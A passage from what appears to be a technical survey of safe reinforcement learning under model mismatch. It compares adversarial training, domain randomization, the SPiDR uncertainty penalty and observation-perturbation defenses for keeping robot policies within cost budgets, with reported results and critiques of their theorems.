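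Bossens tested the method on inventory management and two small grid worlds, with 20 training runs each. In the first grid world, which had a cost budget of 3, the policy stayed within budget even under severe perturbations and achieved a return comparable to an unconstrained policy's. Versions that computed the worst case directly, without an adversary, did not find the goal, although two of them satisfied the constraint.

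The adversarial method did less well in the hardest test, where half of all moves in the second grid world failed and sent the robot in the worst direction. Bossens reports a *penalized return*, which subtracts 500 for each unit of cost over budget. The adversarial method scored −1,437, and ordinary constrained training scored −1,682. If each of the 100 steps can lose at most 1 point of return, as the scores elsewhere suggest, the adversarial method exceeded the budget by at least 2.7. The budget on the same scale is only about 0.6. Even the best method in that test, which scored −1,259, must have been far over budget, and perhaps no policy could have met it.

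### Two adversaries and a constraint at every step

Li, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness*, train two adversaries, one to violate safety and one to lower reward. Both control an outside disturbance, such as a push, chosen from a set that the designer defines. The constraint is stricter than a cost budget because every state the robot visits must be safe.

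A policy that is safe now may be unable to stay safe. Suppose a car travels at 10 m/s toward a wall 10 m away. On a dry road it can brake at 8 m/s² and stop in 6.25 m. If a disturbance halves its braking, it needs 12.5 m and will hit the wall whatever the policy does. Li and colleagues use the term *robust invariant set* for the states from which some policy can stay safe against every permitted disturbance. Inside this set, their method, DRAC, optimizes reward using only actions that keep the car inside. Outside it, DRAC's only objective is to minimize the violation.

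DRAC's underlying procedure provably converges to the best policy when states and actions are finite. The practical version replaces exact calculations with neural networks, so the proof does not directly apply to it. In experiments, DRAC outperformed the alternatives with no adversary and against either kind of adversary. But DRAC has no expected-cost budget, so its results provide little evidence about overshoot.

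### Making a guide robust before transfer

Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025), in *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use disturbances to train a policy that will supervise later learning. This policy, the *guide*, trains in simulation with no task, only a cost budget and a bonus for moving around, since it could otherwise satisfy the constraint by standing still. A new policy, the *student*, then learns the real task in an environment with different dynamics. When the student incurs a cost, the guide takes over for the rest of the episode, which limits the damage but cannot prevent the first unsafe step.

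To make the guide robust, they disturb its actions:

$$a=(1-\alpha)\,a_{\text{guide}}+\alpha\,a_{\text{disturbance}}.$$

The disturbance is either random noise or the output of an adversary that tries to maximize cost, with $\alpha$ between 0.06 and 0.35. A third option rewards the guide for behaving less predictably, but the guide failed to learn a proper policy when this reward was too large.

Zubia and colleagues prove that if a guide stays within budget under all dynamics within a large enough distance $\delta$ of the simulator's, it also stays within budget under every possible target dynamics. The theorem assumes that the target dynamics form a bounded set, that the target budget is no tighter than the simulator's, and that the guide's observations retain everything relevant to safety. The proof sets $\delta$ to the distance of the farthest target dynamics, so the conclusion follows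 almost immediately. It is harder to determine how much noise yields a given $\delta$, and they acknowledge that this can be derived theoretically only in special cases.

They measured it instead. A small simulated robot had to avoid hazards while its mass and friction each varied from half to one and a half times the nominal value, in 64 combinations. The table gives the expected cost of each guide under its worst combination, and the medians are over six values of $\alpha$:

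| Guide | One hazard | Five hazards | Eight hazards and eight movable objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | 5 | 8 | 25 |
| No disturbance | 805 | 863 | 537 |
| Random noise, median | 458 | 312 | 680 |
| Random noise, lowest | 2.3 | 91 | 90 |
| Adversary, median | 767 | 670 | 297 |
| Adversary, lowest | 39 | 211 | 166 |

Of the 36 guides trained with noise or an adversary, only two met the budget in their worst case, assuming that budgets and costs are both measured as episode totals. Both were trained with random noise in the easiest environment. The adversary lowered the worst-case cost more often than random noise did, in 15 of 18 cases compared with 12 of 18, but never brought it within budget. Most guides were safe under the nominal dynamics, so the high costs come mainly from the changes in mass and friction.

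Zubia and colleagues trained only one batch of guides and warn against comparing values of $\alpha$. In the easiest environment, for example, the worst-case cost was 781 at $\alpha=0.17$ and 2.3 at $\alpha=0.23$. Such a sharp difference could easily be due to chance in a single training run.

A robust guide does not always train a student well. Some guides that were safe in simulation gave the student little protection in the worst target environments. In the one full comparison of student training, with a heavy robot on a low-friction floor, a guide trained with random noise kept the student safe almost from the start and improved its early return, while an ordinary guide did not. All of these tests took place in simulation.

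### When the adversary and the policy chase each other

How much a learned adversary helps depends on how well it is trained. Suppose a drone flies down a corridor and the adversary can blow it left or right. If the wind has been pushing left, the drone learns to keep right, where a push to the right does more harm. The adversary switches to pushing right, the drone moves left, and the wind changes again. Keeping to the middle would be safe in either wind, but the drone's policy and the adversary can keep switching sides because each responds to the other's latest change.

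Bossens saw oscillations in earlier methods that recompute the worst case directly. If the critic wrongly rates one state as the worst, those methods immediately make that state more likely after every action, so the training data change abruptly. An adversary that starts from the nominal dynamics and changes them gradually made training in the first grid world much smoother, but on inventory management it scored −3,059, compared with 32 for direct computation.

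A weak adversary also makes a policy look safer than it is, because low cost during training may only mean that the adversary failed to find the policy's weakness. Researchers can check this by freezing the policy and training a new adversary against it from scratch.

### Shifts the adversary never produced

Each method prepares the policy only for the changes that method can generate. RAMU scales the movements it has recorded, so if a foot never slides sideways during training, scaling that movement to 120% still gives zero. An action adversary can send a bad command to a motor, but it can't make a leg longer or apply a force that the motors couldn't produce. R3C covers changes in leg length only if someone included them in training.

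Adding simulators to R3C helps only if the designer knows which parameters matter. Bossens criticizes the method for relying on a few simulators and proposes sets that contain many more dynamics. But such sets also include dynamics that no robot would meet, which can make the policy needlessly cautious.

Among later work, *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) keeps the worst-case formulation but changes the optimization method. *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems* (2026) seeks guarantees for a narrower class of systems, in which one part drives the next. As and colleagues consider robust methods provably safe but difficult to scale, and they add uncertainty about the simulator to the cost constraint instead of training an adversary. Tangri and Calliess's pre-deployment test can reject a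 policy whose real cost is too high even if nobody anticipated the change that raised it, provided the recorded data come from the real system.

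## Does randomizing the simulator keep costs within budget?

Adversarial training is rare among engineers who move policies from simulators to robots. The standard tool is *domain randomization*, in which the designer draws the simulator's physical parameters at random, so that the policy practices on many slightly different robots and floors. Let $\xi$ be one set of parameters, $p_\xi$ the dynamics it produces, and $\mu$ the distribution from which the designer draws it. As and colleagues write the constrained version as

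$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mu}\big[J_{p_\xi}(\pi)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mu}\big[C_{p_\xi}(\pi)\big]\le d.$$

Randomizing the simulator is easy to implement. Hundreds of simulators run in parallel, each with its own parameters. The algorithm pools their data and updates the Lagrange multiplier using the pooled cost.

Suppose the budget is 25 and there are two equally likely simulators, one with a firm floor and one with a slippery floor. A policy with a cost of 10 on the firm floor and 40 on the slippery one has an average cost of 25, so it satisfies the constraint and the multiplier does not rise. But if half of real floors are firm and half are slippery, half of all deployments will have a cost of 40, which is 60% over budget.

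An ordinary CMDP also averages over chance events, but those vary from one episode to the next, so a single robot's average cost approaches the expected cost over time. The floor stays the same across episodes, so a robot in a building with slippery floors incurs a cost of 40 per episode for as long as it works there. Lower costs on firm floors elsewhere don't protect the people around it.

The average cost also depends on how often each condition occurs in the real world. If 70% of real floors are slippery, the same policy has an average cost of 31 and exceeds the budget even on average.

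### Constraints on the average, the tail and the worst simulator

A designer can require more than a good average cost. The following table checks two policies against three requirements, using ten equally likely simulators and a budget of 25. Policy A has a cost of 15 in eight simulators, 50 in another and 80 in the last. Policy B also has a cost of 15 in eight, but 20 and 30 in the other two.

| Requirement | Policy A | Policy B |
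|---|---|---|
| Average cost at most 25 | 25, within budget | 17, within budget |
| Average over the worst fifth at most 25 | 65, over budget | 25, within budget |
| Cost at most 25 in every simulator | 80 in the worst, over budget | 30 in the worst, over budget |

Requiring every simulator to meet the same budget is equivalent to requiring the worst one to meet it, which is the robust constrained MDP again. Separate constraints are more flexible because each can have its own limit. *Natural Policy Gradient and Actor Critic Methods for Constrained Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trains one policy for several MDPs with different dynamics and rewards. It maximizes the average return while keeping each MDP's return between its own lower and upper bounds. The same structure would let a designer allow a higher cost on ice than on a dry floor. However, it needs a finite list of environments,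 so when the parameters vary continuously, the values between samples have no constraint.

*Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandit Problems with Auxiliary Safety Constraints* (2019) compares a constraint on the average with a separate constraint for each situation. It studies *contextual bandits*, problems in which an algorithm sees a situation and makes a single choice. In its example, a service chooses settings for video uploads. A constraint on average reliability could leave low-quality uploads unaffected while making high-quality uploads less reliable, so the paper's method enforces the constraint for each upload.

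*Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) covers a selector that chooses between controllers under either an average or a per-situation constraint. The average constraint requires only a policy that is safe on average with some margin, but the situations must be drawn independently from one distribution. The per-situation constraint requires a policy that is safe with a margin in every situation, usually a known fallback controller, but it bounds the violation in every episode, even if an adversary picks the situations. A policy trained by domain randomization has a harder task than this selector because it usually cannot observe which parameters it is facing.

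A tail constraint lies between the average and the worst case. The usual measure is *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average of the worst fraction $\epsilon$ of outcomes. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) defines it through the quantiles of the cost. If $q(u)$ is the cost that a share $u$ of outcomes exceed, the CVaR is

$$\frac{1}{\epsilon}\int_0^{\epsilon}q(u)\,du.$$

Setting $\epsilon$ to 1 gives the plain average, and shrinking it toward zero approaches the worst case.

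Most work on CVaR constraints concerns unlucky episodes in a single environment. For example, *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) evaluates five standard algorithms on three navigation tasks and looks for policies whose mean cost is within budget but whose worst 10% of episodes average more than the budget. A policy can pass that test in its training simulator and still exceed the budget on another floor. If its cost is 10 in every episode on the firm floor and 40 in every episode on the slippery one, the worst 10% of episodes on each floor have the same cost as the average episode there.

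Queeney and Benosman come closer to measuring tail risk over dynamics. Their RAMU framework can use CVaR as its risk measure, although their tests used the Wang transform. But RAMU applies the measure separately at each step, as if the robot's mass could change between steps, whereas CVaR over whole simulators would keep the mass fixed for the episode.

### Randomizing the right parameter and the wrong one

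Queeney and Benosman also tested plain domain randomization on the five tasks they used for RAMU. One version trained on some of the altered environments used in the test. Another randomized a different physical parameter from the one the test changed.

| Training | Cases within budget | Return relative to standard | Cost relative to standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard safe training, one simulator | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
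| Randomizing the tested parameter | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| Randomizing another parameter | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |

Randomizing the tested parameter gave the highest return of any method in the comparison, ahead of RAMU at 1.08, and brought many more cases within budget. About one case in four still exceeded the budget, although the policy had trained on part of the test range. An averaged constraint allows this because it limits only the average cost, not the cost in each case. Randomizing the wrong parameter made almost no difference to safety.

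### SPiDR's penalty for uncertainty

SPiDR, the method of As and colleagues, keeps the averaged constraint but adds a charge for relying on the simulator where it may be wrong. It starts from a bound on the real cost. Averaging the earlier Wasserstein bound over the randomized simulators gives

$$C_{p^\star}(\pi)\le \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mu}\big[C_{p_\xi}(\pi)\big]+\frac{\gamma L_C}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mu}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\big[D_W(p_\xi,p^\star)(s,a)\big],$$

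where the inner average is over the states and actions that the policy visits in simulator $\xi$. The size of the second term therefore depends on the policy. A robot that avoids the states where the simulators are inaccurate has a smaller gap between simulated and real cost.

This suggests moving the gap into the cost at each step, so that ordinary constrained training learns to avoid it. The ideal penalized cost is

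$$\tilde c(s,a)=c(s,a)+\frac{\gamma L_C}{1-\gamma}\,\max_{\xi}D_W(p_\xi,p^\star)(s,a).$$

Because the penalty uses the maximum, it is large enough no matter which simulator is farthest from reality. If the average penalized cost in simulation is within budget, the unpenalized cost on the real system is too.

This penalty is larger than the bound requires. Penalties accumulate over an episode just as costs do, so a penalty of $\gamma L_C D_W$ per step would be enough. The extra factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ makes it 100 times larger at $\gamma=0.99$. A policy that meets the penalized budget is still safe, but there may be no such policy. In the earlier two-action example, the smaller penalty adds 0.9 to the cost of each action and leaves $a_2$ exactly on budget, while the larger one adds 9 and puts both actions over budget.

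In any case, a designer cannot compute the ideal penalty, because $L_C$ and $D_W$ depend on the unknown real dynamics. SPiDR replaces it with the disagreement among simulators. From the same state and action, $n$ randomly drawn simulators each predict a next state $s_i$, and SPiDR adds up the variances of the predictions over the state's coordinates:

$$v(s,a)=\sum_j \text{Var}(s_{1,j},\ldots,s_{n,j}).$$

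If four simulators predict forward speeds of 2.0, 2.1, 2.3 and 2.4 m/s and their other predictions are identical, $v$ is 0.025. SPiDR then uses $c+\lambda v$ as the cost, where $\lambda$ is a fixed penalty weight, not the Lagrange multiplier, and controls how cautious the training is.

Training proceeds as follows:

1. Draw a batch of simulators, and an ensemble of $n$ more for each.
2. At each step, let the policy choose an action and run it in the main simulator to get the reward, cost and next state.
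3. Apply the same action from the same state in each ensemble member, and compute $v$ from the predicted next states.
4. Record the step with the cost $c+\lambda v$, and continue from the main simulator's next state.
5. Train the policy on the recorded data with any algorithm for CMDPs.

SPiDR differs from ordinary domain randomization only in the cost it records. Like SPiDR, R3C tries an action in several altered simulators, but it uses its critics to estimate how bad each next state would be. SPiDR measures only how far apart the next states are, so it also penalizes uncertainty that poses no danger.

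### Setting the penalty weight and the ensemble size

As and colleagues recommend recording the typical size of $v$ during training and choosing $\lambda$ so that the penalty is about as large as the cost of an unsafe step. If $v$ is typically 0.025 and an unsafe step has a cost of 1, $\lambda$ should be around 40. The designer then lowers $\lambda$ in trials on the real system.

A weight that suits one robot is a poor guide to what will suit another, because $v$ depends on the units of the state. Recording joint angles in degrees instead of radians makes their contribution to $v$ about 3,300 times larger. On a cartpole balancing task, As and colleagues tried nine weights from 0 to 0.95 with several ranges of motor strength. A weight of 0.6 kept the cost within budget for every range but reduced the reward somewhat.

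The ensemble needs at least two members, since a single prediction has no variance and the method becomes plain domain randomization. In tests with 1 to 128 members on three walking and running tasks, ensembles of eight or more kept costs within budget on all three. Using up to 32 members added little to the training time, and larger ensembles barely changed the return.

Tightening the simulated budget, say from 25 to 15, is simpler than SPiDR's penalty, but the 10-unit margin doesn't shrink when the policy avoids states where the simulators disagree. On the cartpole, disagreement grew with the force of the action and was highest near the upright position, where small differences decide which way the pole falls. SPiDR penalizes those states and restricts the policy less elsewhere.

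### What the safety theorem assumes

As and colleagues prove that any solution to the problem with the ideal penalty satisfies $C_{p^\star}(\pi)\le d$ on the real system. The proof rests on these conditions:

- The real system and the simulators differ only in their dynamics.
- For every policy, the expected future cost has a finite Lipschitz constant in the real environment and in every simulator.
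- The distance between the real dynamics and each simulator's is finite at every state and action.
- Some policy meets the penalized budget.
- The penalty is at least as large as the ideal one, and so covers the real discrepancy.

The theorem depends mostly on the last condition, but it does not prove that disagreement among simulators satisfies that condition, and in general it doesn't. Suppose a race car slides 20 cm wide in a corner, while every simulator predicts the same path without a slide. Then $v$ is zero, and so is the penalty for any $\lambda$.

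A separate theorem connects $v$ to the real discrepancy. With probability at least $1-\alpha$ over the random draw of the ensemble, the distance from the real dynamics to the farthest simulator is at most

$$C_1\,v(s,a)+C_2\,\varepsilon+e_n,$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants and $e_n$ is a correction for the limited size of the ensemble, which shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The number $\varepsilon$ comes from what As and colleagues call a mild sim-to-real gap. Let $p_\mu$ be the average of all the simulators' dynamics. They assume that both the real dynamics and every individual simulator are within a KL divergence of $\varepsilon$ from $p_\mu$.

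This assumption excludes the sliding car. If no simulator ever puts the car where it really ends up, $p_\mu$ gives that outcome zero probability, the KL divergence is infinite and no finite $\varepsilon$ satisfies the assumption. So the theorem covers only effects that the simulators already produce with some probability, even if too rarely. Simulation can't show whether the simulators leave out an effect entirely, because that depends on $p^\star$.

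The assumption also limits how much the simulators may differ, and many common simulators violate it. A physics engine without random noise produces a single next state for each set of parameters. If the designer varies the mass continuously, the average over all masses gives that exact state zero probability, so the divergence is again infinite. Adding noise to the simulated motion avoids this.

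Even when $\varepsilon$ is finite, the bound contains terms that $v$ does not measure, so the weight $\lambda$ must be large enough to cover them. A large enough $\lambda$ exists only because As and colleagues also assume that the predictions have a minimum spread $c_3$ at every state and action. The constant $C_1$ is $2/c_3$, so a smaller minimum spread requires a larger weight. This is because variance shrinks with the square of the spread. If the spread falls from 10 cm to 1 cm, the penalty falls a hundredfold, but the real error may fall only tenfold or not at all.

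The theorem also assumes a bounded state space, and its proof relies on results for a finite number of states. The correction $e_n$ becomes small only when the ensemble is large compared with the number of states. A robot with continuous joint angles has infinitely many states, so an ensemble of eight is far too small for the bound to be informative. For real robots, the theorem is better read as a reason to expect ensemble disagreement to be useful than as a guarantee.

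The proof also requires $\lambda$ to be large enough at every state, but the policy's total cost depends only on whether the penalties cover the gap on average. As and colleagues checked the average on six simulated tasks by comparing the penalty with the difference between training and test costs. The penalty was larger on all six, though only barely on a walking humanoid. A designer cannot run this check before deployment, because it requires measuring the cost in the new environment.

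### Six tasks with a different simulator for the test

In those six tasks, the test changed something that training had held fixed or left out. A motor's *gear* is the factor that converts a command into force.

| Task | Varied in training | New in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Cartpole swing-up | Gear | Pole length |
| Walker | Gear | Torso length |
| Running quadruped | Gears that lift and extend the legs | Torso density, friction, gear that turns the legs sideways |
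| Walking humanoid | Hip gears | Friction, knee gear |
| Navigation among hazards | Gears | Damping, mass |
| Race car | Parameters of a simplified car | Tire forces, detailed motor behavior |

As and colleagues trained each method with five seeds. SPiDR met the cost budget on all six tasks, while nominal training and plain randomization each exceeded it on at least one. For the humanoid, quadruped, walker and race car, SPiDR's return was competitive with the best achievable on the test dynamics. RAMU performed about as well as SPiDR on the first four tasks in the table.

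The methods differed most clearly on the race car, where only SPiDR stayed within budget. The cost is the car's kinetic energy whenever it hits one of three obstacles, plus 1 for each step outside the arena, so doubling the speed of a collision quadruples its cost. The training simulator ignores the forces between tire and ground, and no setting of its parameters can add them.

Disagreement should be uninformative in this situation, so SPiDR's success needs another explanation. A plausible one is that the simulators differ in how strongly the car responds to the throttle, so they disagree most when it accelerates hard. Penalizing disagreement would then slow the car down, and the missing tire forces matter less at low speed. If so, the penalty worked because two sources of error happened to be large in the same states. It would not help with an omitted effect that is strongest where the simulators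 agree, such as a motor that sticks at low speed.

All six tests changed something that plain randomization had never varied, which makes its failure less surprising. The same was true when Queeney and Benosman randomized the wrong parameter. The results show that SPiDR tolerates omissions that plain randomization does not, but they don't show how the two compare when the designer randomizes the right parameters.

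SPiDR's penalty also worked with other learning algorithms. On cartpole balancing, As and colleagues used a method that adds a running total of cost to the state and penalizes the policy once the total passes the budget. With plain randomization, that policy still exceeded its budget under the test dynamics, so tracking cost in simulation evidently does not make up for wrong dynamics. A sufficiently large disagreement penalty brought the policy back within budget. As and colleagues also tested a cartpole policy whose only input was grayscale images, computing the penalty from the simulator's true state. That policy stayed within budget, and training took about 10% longer.

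Two later papers have used SPiDR. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* trained its initial policies with SPiDR in all its simulated experiments, and later learning in those experiments also stayed within budget. Tangri and Calliess compared SPiDR with their own method, Dejavu, on the running robot, the hazard regions and a small frozen lake with icy tiles to avoid. SPiDR stayed safe on all three over 20 seeds but earned less reward than Dejavu.

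They add that SPiDR's penalty weight had to be tuned for each production environment. The comparison therefore shows that a safe weight exists for each task, but not that a designer could pick it without information about the real system. They also object that SPiDR's guarantee applies to the training procedure, not to the individual policy it produces. A designer who doubts the mild-gap assumption cannot confirm from SPiDR alone that a particular policy is safe, and would need a test like Dejavu's.

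### How wide should the randomization be?

Randomizing more widely does not always keep a policy within its cost budget. On the simulated race car, As and colleagues widened the range of a throttle parameter, which controls how fast the car can drive, in steps from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9. Policies trained with plain randomization exceeded the budget with every range.

The missing tire forces are one likely reason, but constraining the average cost can produce the same result without them. Suppose a policy's cost is 50 times the throttle setting. Over the range 0.4 to 0.6, its cost runs from 20 to 30 and averages 25. Over 0.1 to 0.9, it runs from 5 to 45 and still averages 25, because the wider range adds dangerous and harmless cars equally. A policy that met its budget over the narrow range therefore still meets it over the wide one, and its cost on a real car with a setting of 0.6 is still 30.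 A worst-case constraint would become harder to meet, because the highest cost rises from 30 to 45.

If the cost rises more than proportionally with the parameter, widening the range raises the average cost and makes the policy more careful. But too wide a range can make the budget impossible to meet. Suppose that in one simulator out of twenty the robot falls at once under any policy and incurs a cost of 1,000. Those falls alone add 50 to the average, so no policy can meet a budget of 25. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) states that very broad randomization can introduce such unsolvable scenarios and that the choice of range depends on the problem.

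*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) measured how the randomization range affects a humanoid that follows speed commands. The typical error in forward speed was 0.345 m/s with narrow ranges, 0.265 m/s with wide ones and 0.201 m/s with an intermediate set adapted from earlier work. Errors in sideways speed and turning hardly changed. These figures measure task performance, and the range that gives the most accurate walking may not keep cost lowest, so a designer with a cost budget would have to repeat the comparison with cost as the outcome.

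The shape of the distribution matters as well as its width. *Physical AI* (2026) points out that a range containing the true value can still be of little use if training almost never samples near that value. When the constraint applies to average cost, rarely sampled simulators have little influence on the multiplier. If the slippery floor made up 2% of training, a cost of 400 there would add 8 to the average.

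*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends measuring the important dynamics first and randomizing only what remains uncertain. It also advises against implausible combinations of parameters, which can train the wrong behavior into the policy. For instance, a robot's mass and moments of inertia should vary together. Without those measurements, the distribution would need to be wider to cover the added uncertainty. *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a wider distribution covers larger errors in the model but makes learning harder and may make the policy more conservative.

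Automatic domain randomization removes some of the guesswork by starting with narrow ranges and widening each one when the policy performs well enough, normally on the task itself. A designer could instead widen a range only while the policy's cost at the edge of that range stays below the budget $d$. Each range would then stop widening where the constraint first fails, and the final ranges would show the conditions under which the policy had met its budget in simulation.

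## What happens when the policy's observations are wrong?

A policy acts on sensor readings, not on the true state, so wrong readings can cause it to exceed its cost budget even when the real dynamics match the simulator's exactly.

Let $\nu(s)$ be the observation the policy receives when the true state is $s$. The policy draws its action from $\pi(\cdot|\nu(s))$, while the next state and the cost still depend on $s$. Researchers usually limit the error by requiring every number in the observation to be within $\varepsilon$ of its true value, and they call such a $\nu$ a *perturbation* of size $\varepsilon$.

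Perturbing the observations of a policy $\pi$ has the same effect as running another policy, $\pi\circ\nu$, in the original environment. Any result that holds for every policy in that environment therefore also holds for $\pi\circ\nu$.

### Why a higher return can mean a violation

The paper in which Liu and colleagues proved that an optimal constrained policy spends its whole budget was mainly about such perturbations. It introduces a *maximum-cost* perturbation and a *maximum-reward* perturbation:

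$$\nu_{\text{MC}}=\arg\max_{\nu}C_p(\pi\circ\nu),\qquad \nu_{\text{MR}}=\arg\max_{\nu}J_p(\pi\circ\nu).$$

The *effectiveness* of a perturbation is the cost it adds, $C_p(\pi\circ\nu)-C_p(\pi)$. Its *stealth* is the change in return, $J_p(\pi\circ\nu)-J_p(\pi)$, and a perturbation is stealthy if the return does not fall. Liu and colleagues reason that operators can easily monitor speed and progress but may not notice a safety problem until something collides. A sharp drop in return would alert the operator, but an increase probably would not.

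Any policy with a higher return than the best policy within the budget must exceed the budget. So if $\pi$ is that best policy and wrong readings raise its return, $\pi\circ\nu$ violates the constraint. If a running robot has a speed limit, for example, a speed reading that is too low makes it run faster, which raises both the reward and the cost. A reading that is too high slows the robot down, which reduces the reward but makes it safer.

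The proof applies only to an exactly optimal policy, and only if errors of size $\varepsilon$ can raise its return. A trained policy with unused budget could get a somewhat higher return and still satisfy the constraint.

### Smooth policies and distance from hazards

Liu and colleagues also bound the damage. Let $L$ measure how sharply the policy reacts to its readings, so that an error of size $\varepsilon$ changes the probability of any set of actions by at most $L\varepsilon$. Let $p_s$ be the highest probability, over all actions, of entering an unsafe state directly from $s$. If only the reading in state $s$ is wrong, the expected cost from there rises by at most

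$$2L\varepsilon\,c_{\max}\Big(p_s+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\Big).$$

If every reading in the episode may be wrong, a policy that met its budget satisfies

$$C_p(\pi\circ\nu)\le d+2L\varepsilon\,c_{\max}\Big(\frac{1}{1-\gamma}+\frac{4\gamma L\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big)\Big(\max_s p_s+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\Big).$$

Both bounds shrink if the policy reacts more smoothly or the errors are smaller. Liu and colleagues also take the $p_s$ term as a reason to keep a safe distance from unsafe states, but with $\gamma=0.99$ this distance changes the bound by at most about 1%, because $p_s$ is at most 1 and $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ is 99. The effect is small because the bound covers the case where one wrong action leads to the maximum cost at every later step, however far away the hazard was.

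For $L\varepsilon=0.001$ and $c_{\max}=1$, the bound on the whole episode allows an increase of about 28 cost units. The reasoning behind the simulation lemma gives a tighter bound of $L\varepsilon\,c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$, or 10, since a wrong reading changes the action much as a wrong simulator changes the next state. Neither bound helps much with realistic errors. Suppose the policy adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to its actions, and a wrong reading moves the average action by 0.01. Then $L\varepsilon$ is about 0.04, and the episode bound allows an increase of more than 13,000, although no policy can incur a discounted cost above 100.

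Designers can build smoothness into the network itself. *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (2023) did this for four simple control tasks, and the reward fell much more slowly as the perturbations grew. The reported results cover reward, not cost. A constraint may also limit how smooth a policy can be. A policy that ignores its sensors has $L=0$, so wrong readings don't affect it, but it can't steer around obstacles. Near an obstacle, a small change in measured distance may require hard braking.

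### Six tasks with a budget of 5

Liu and colleagues tested simulated cars, drones and four-legged "ants" on two tasks. In Run, the robot earns reward for fast progress between two boundaries, and incurs a cost for crossing them or exceeding a speed limit. In Circle, it earns reward for following a circle that extends beyond a safe region, and incurs a cost for leaving that region. The cost budget was 5 and episodes lasted 100 to 300 steps. The perturbation size was 0.05 for the cars and 0.025 for the other robots. These are the results for ordinary Lagrangian policies, averaged over five seeds:

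| Task | Cost, correct readings | Cost, random noise | Cost, maximum-cost | Cost, maximum-reward | Return, correct readings | Return, maximum-reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 0.2 | 16.7 | 184.0 | 184.1 | 561 | 625 |
| Drone-Run | 0.0 | 20.5 | 79.0 | 78.8 | 346 | 359 |
| Ant-Run | 1.3 | 2.2 | 65.6 | 120.7 | 703 | 714 |
| Car-Circle | 1.3 | 29.6 | 38.6 | 89.2 | 447 | 296 |
| Drone-Circle | 4.6 | 14.3 | 24.1 | 20.0 | 707 | 122 |
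| Ant-Circle | 4.5 | 4.9 | 67.4 | 80.6 | 187 | 232 |

With correct readings, all six policies met their cost budgets, and four left most of the budget unused, about 4 or 5 units. The cost increases from wrong readings were much larger than that margin. Random noise alone put four of the six policies over budget, and each of the two designed perturbations put all six over.

On Car-Run, the two designed perturbations had almost identical effects, probably because speeding is the easiest way to raise both reward and cost. The maximum-reward perturbation raised the return in four tasks but lowered it sharply in Car-Circle and Drone-Circle, so it was not stealthy in those two. The perturbations are approximate because they rely on the policy's learned critics to predict which wrong observation will do the most harm.

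The Drone-Circle costs may understate the danger, because a drone that crashes soon after takeoff has little time to accumulate cost. Its episode total can be lower than that of a drone that flies badly for 300 steps. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied the same task with another kind of designed perturbation. As the perturbation grew from 0.01 to 0.20, the cost per step rose from 0.09 to 0.26, while the share of episodes that ended early rose from 4% to 94%.

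Liu and colleagues report results for perturbations designed to minimize reward in four tasks. The cost stayed at 1.2 or less in all four, even though the return on Ant-Circle fell from 187 to 68. Under a standard perturbation that changes the policy's action as much as possible, the cost was almost zero on Car-Run but 48 on Drone-Run. A robustness test that measures only lost reward can therefore miss most of the constraint violations.

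Liu and colleagues found the same weakness when they repeated the car tasks with FOCOPS, CVPO and a Lagrangian version of SAC. Average costs ranged from 14 to 168 under the maximum-cost and maximum-reward perturbations.

### Training on wrong readings

Their remedy is to train the policy on perturbed observations, so the robot acts on $\nu(s)$ throughout training. The algorithm updates the policy and the Lagrange multiplier using the resulting costs, then uses the critics to compute a new perturbation against the updated policy. The perturbation size grows gradually to its final value, because strong perturbations at the start could stop the policy from exploring.

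In theory, a policy that meets its budget under the true maximum-cost perturbation meets it under every perturbation of the same size. The table shows the results of training with the maximum-reward perturbation. "Highest cost" is the highest average cost under any of five perturbations, including random noise.

| Task | Highest cost, ordinary training | Highest cost, adversarial training | Return lost with correct readings |
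|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 184.1 | 0.04 | 11% |
| Drone-Run | 79.0 | 6.6 | 35% |
| Ant-Run | 120.7 | 1.6 | 15% |
| Car-Circle | 89.2 | 2.2 | 39% |
| Drone-Circle | 42.0 | 12.3 | 49% |
| Ant-Circle | 80.6 | 5.7 | 34% |

Adversarial training removed most of the excess cost, although three tasks still went over budget under at least one perturbation. It also cut the Drone-Circle policy's return by about half, even when every observation was correct.

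In five of the six tasks, policies trained against the maximum-cost perturbation exceeded the budget under the maximum-reward perturbation. In all five, their costs were also higher under the maximum-reward perturbation than under the maximum-cost one. The search for the maximum-cost perturbation, which was guided by a learned critic, therefore missed the true maximum that the theoretical guarantee requires.

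How much return a policy loses under adversarial training depends on its return beforehand. With FOCOPS on Car-Circle, adversarial training kept costs below 2 and left the return unchanged at about 305. But the ordinary FOCOPS policy's return was already about a third lower than the ordinary Lagrangian policy's, so it had less return to lose.

Training with random noise did little against designed perturbations, and the cost on Car-Run was still 184. But it worked well against random noise, bringing five of the six tasks within budget. The sixth, Drone-Circle, had a cost of 7.3. The return fell by a quarter on Ant-Circle, but on the other five tasks it either rose or fell by at most 4%. A designer who expects ordinary noise and no attacker could get most of the needed protection this way, while giving up much less reward than with adversarial training.

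### Later defenses disagree

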